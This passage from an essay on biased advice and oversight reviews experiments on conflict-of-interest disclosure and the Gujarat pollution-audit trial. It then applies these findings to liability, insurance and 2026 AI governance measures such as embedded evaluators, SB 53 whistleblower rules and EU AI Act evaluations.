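The remaining gap in the second group was small enough to be due to chance. The instructions also gave these students a mild warning that people often overlook the weaknesses in their own case. Since warnings had failed before, the writing exercise probably made the difference. However, some students may have guessed what the researchers wanted, and the experiment was fairly small.

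This exercise could help a sincere founder, who has been asking whether each failure has an innocent explanation, because he now has to ask whether it points to a real problem. It would not affect the engineer, who already knows the product's weaknesses and could fill the page with trivial ones.

Setting a threshold before a test should help for a similar reason. Suppose the founder agrees that three failures in 200 trials will stop the launch. If he then sees five, he can still think of excuses for them, but the excuses no longer affect the decision. Without the agreement, he could have dismissed three of the five and launched. The lawsuit experiment did not test thresholds, so this is an inference from how motivated reasoning works. The safeguard depends on someone else controlling the threshold. Rush set all the alert thresholds for Titan's monitoring system himself, so he could presumably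 have changed them.

In blind review, an assessor does not know whose product she is judging. For example, she could score the answers of several AI models without knowing which company made each one. This guards against bias from loyalty as well as from money. In experiments by Moore and colleagues, advisers paid a flat fee still favoured their clients, so an assessor who knows whose side she is on may be biased even if she gains nothing from the result.

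### Disclosing the conflict

Companies and professional bodies often deal with a financial interest by disclosing it. In principle, listeners can then discount what they hear. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) argues that disclosure can make things worse, because people discount biased advice too little and advisers exaggerate more.

Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes the experiment, which involved 147 students and six jars of coins worth $18.16 on average. Advisers examined each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. They suggested a value to an estimator, who saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers earned more if the estimator was accurate, while others earned more if the estimator guessed high. Advisers also gave a private estimate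 and earned money if it was accurate. Comparing this estimate with their advice shows how far the advice departed from what they believed.

| How the adviser earned money | Average advice | Advice compared with the adviser's own private estimate |
|---|---|---|
| From an accurate guess, disclosed | $16.48 | Within $1 |
| From a high guess, not disclosed | $20.16 | $3.32 higher |
| From a high guess, disclosed | $24.16 | More than $7 higher |

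In the coin experiment, disclosure more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration. Advisers earned more when their conflict was disclosed, and estimators earned less. Some advisers may have been compensating because they expected estimators to discount their advice, and others may have felt less guilty because the estimator had been warned. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes a later study in which people judged misleading advice less unethical if a disclosure came before it.

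Disclosure can also put pressure on the person receiving the advice. Loewenstein and colleagues offered people a choice between two prize draws, one worth on average more than twice as much as the other. Some advisers gained only if the chooser picked the worse draw. When these advisers recommended it, 52% of choosers picked it if they did not know about the conflict, and 81% if the adviser disclosed it. After disclosure, choosers trusted the advice less but felt uncomfortable rejecting it and implying that the adviser was corrupt. They were less likely to follow it if the disclosure came privately from somebody else, or if they could choose in private.

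Other experiments have found that disclosure improves advice. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that those experiments made lying unrealistically easy to spot. In one, advisers knew what range the right answer fell in, and many gave answers outside it. In another, investors could punish bad advice with certainty. Cain and Banker conclude that disclosure works poorly in medicine, where most biased doctors are not lying. Cain is defending his own earlier study, but the experiments do differ in this way.

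However, the coin experiment is not very good evidence about sincere bias either, since the advisers mostly exaggerated beyond their own private estimates. It shows that disclosure can fail even against deliberate exaggeration, if nobody can prove that it was deliberate. A sincere founder, by contrast, can disclose his shares, feel that he has been honest, and go on believing what he believed before. His listeners then know that he has an interest, but they don't know whether to double his estimate of the risk or multiply it by ten.

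*Biased Advice* (Robertson, 2010) compared several policies experimentally and found that having an unbiased adviser improved laypeople's performance more than anything else. Disclosure also helped when such an adviser was available. But people were poor judges of when they needed one, so Robertson suggests that governments require or subsidise second opinions. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy) suggests that compulsory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Competition is less likely to help with rare disasters, because until one happens, customers can't learn which company was too optimistic.

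### Auditors the company doesn't choose

A second opinion is of little use if the company can buy the one it wants. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Many factories there had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution.

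The system already had safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. Yet a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300). Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues estimate in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013) that a proper audit cost 20,000 to 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

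The experiment covered 473 plants. For two years, 233 of them used a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees and the least accurate 35,000.

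Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit. The new system reduced these false readings by about 80%. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully at the plants that had not hired them, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

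This is strong evidence that an auditor's independence matters, but the researchers introduced all four changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed. The trial is also better evidence about false reporting than about sincere bias, because an auditor who makes up a reading does not believe it. Assigned auditors may also reduce sincere bias, because they work for neither the plant nor its critics and so have no side to take, but the evidence for this comes mainly from the experiments in which taking a side changed people's private judgements.

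More inspections alone achieved less. In another part of the trial, the researchers raised government inspections from about two to about four per plant each year. The regulator cited more violations, but a preliminary analysis found no significant fall in pollution. Duflo and colleagues suggest this was because several steps still separated an inspection from any penalty.

### Why liability deters a believer too little

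Strict liability helps the victims after an accident, whatever the company's managers believed. But it deters managers beforehand only in proportion to the risk they think they are taking.

Suppose a product has a 10% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, and a safeguard costing $400 million would remove the risk. The expected harm is $1 billion, so the company should buy the safeguard. A liar knows the chance is 10%, someone who has avoided the test results suspects it is about 5%, and a sincere believer puts it at 1%.

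| | Liar (10%) | Avoider (5%) | Believer (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected bill if the company must pay for all the harm | $1 billion | $500 million | $100 million |
| Does he buy the safeguard? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Expected bill if the company has only $3 billion to pay with | $300 million | $150 million | $30 million |
| Does he buy the safeguard? | No | No | No |

With these invented numbers, strict liability works on the liar and the avoider as long as the company can pay. The avoider can no longer save money by staying ignorant, but the believer still thinks the safeguard costs four times what it is worth. A court could try to correct for this by multiplying damages by ten, but few companies could pay $100 billion.

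Compulsory insurance would work better if an insurer could estimate the risk. An insurer that put the chance at 10% would charge at least $1 billion, but almost nothing for this risk if the company bought the safeguard. The founder would then save about $600 million by buying it, even if he thought the insurer's estimate was much too high. But nobody can calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe with much confidence, and an insurer might not be able to pay for one. A regulator could also require the safeguard, but would need to know that it works.

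### When candour becomes evidence

A written list of a product's weaknesses can correct a founder's judgement, but it can also help people who later sue him. VandeHei and Allen (2026) argue in *Behind the Curtain* that the AI companies that warn most honestly create the most evidence that they could foresee the harm. The two columnists predict that company lawyers will push for less candour. This is plausible, since the nonprofits' lawsuit of November 2026 already relies on such warnings.

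If engineers are punished for candour, they may stop writing down their worries. That makes lies harder to prove, so a liar who already knows the danger may be glad of the silence. It can also make sincere bias worse, because a founder who believes there is little risk loses the warnings that might have changed his mind.

VandeHei and Allen also give the companies' likely reply, that they often spoke about the dangers and tried to protect users. That is a good defence if the company acted on the warnings. An engineer's memo is evidence of care if the company then ran a new test and delayed the launch, but if the launch went ahead unchanged, the memo suggests that managers knew of a risk and ignored it, unless they had good reasons to think the engineer was wrong. Staying silent is not safe either, since a company can be negligent without knowing of the danger.

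Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence protects companies that make safety improvements after someone is injured. The injured person can't use those improvements to prove negligence or a product defect. Lawmakers could extend similar protection to internal warnings, but a broad version would also protect liars. It might have kept Helmut Wakeham's information about smoking in pregnancy out of the tobacco trial. A narrower rule could protect only warnings that the company promptly sent to a regulator. Employees could then be franker, and the company could not keep the danger to itself without losing that protection.

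### AI safeguards in December 2026

ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could help against all three patterns. They may see a bad result before anyone can hide it, question an explanation that the staff find convincing, and ask for a test that nobody wanted to run.

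Evaluators need to be independent of the company in practice. If the company can choose them, dismiss them or stop them from publishing, a liar can easily control them. A sincere founder might also prefer evaluators who seem sensible to him, and those would often be the ones who agree with him. Evaluators who spend years among the staff may come to share the staff's views. Rotating evaluators would reduce that risk, but Gujarat rotated its auditors and many of their reports were still false.

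The audits that Illinois requires have an advantage over a voluntary promise, because a founder who is sure of his product can't decline them. How well they work will depend largely on who chooses and pays the auditors. If developers hire the auditors, the auditors will have the same incentive to please their clients as those in Gujarat. It would be better to assign auditors at random and pay them from a common fund, though this would be difficult if only a few firms were qualified to audit advanced AI.

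AI is also harder to audit than chimney smoke. An engineer can measure the smoke again the following week, but nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe. An AI auditor can repeat a particular test, such as whether a model helps with a cyberattack, and can check whether the company followed its own rules. Her judgment will be much less reliable if she has to certify that the overall risk is low.

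The White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 also provides for an outside auditor, internal controls and a board committee, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so a liar could sign it for the publicity and hire a lenient auditor. It could help a company whose leaders sincerely want to catch their own mistakes, but board members and staff who hold shares may have the same bias as the chief executive, so internal controls are a weak remedy for a belief the whole company shares.

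SB 53's whistleblower rules mainly help against lies and avoidance. California protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger of catastrophe or a breach of the law. An engineer on another team may not have this protection. Companies can't use contracts to stop protected employees from reporting, which is important after OpenAI's exit agreements. Large developers must also provide a way to report concerns anonymously inside the company. An employee needs only reasonable cause to believe there is a danger, so she doesn't have to show that anyone lied. But the rules don't help if the safety staff share their managers' optimism.

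Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the makers of general-purpose AI models without waiting for an insider to come forward. If the documents are not enough to check whether a company is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. An evaluation can expose a liar, and it gives a sincere founder an opinion from someone he did not choose. Companies also gain less by not testing, because the Commission may run the missing test. However, more inspections did little in Gujarat without a credible penalty, so the Commission also has to be willing to act on what it finds.

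These measures are better at checking a company's models and conduct than its reasons for competing. AI leaders who sincerely fear the technology but conclude that they should build it may pass every audit honestly. An evaluator can tell Anthropic that a model failed a test, but none of these measures requires her to judge whether the world would be safer if Anthropic stopped competing.
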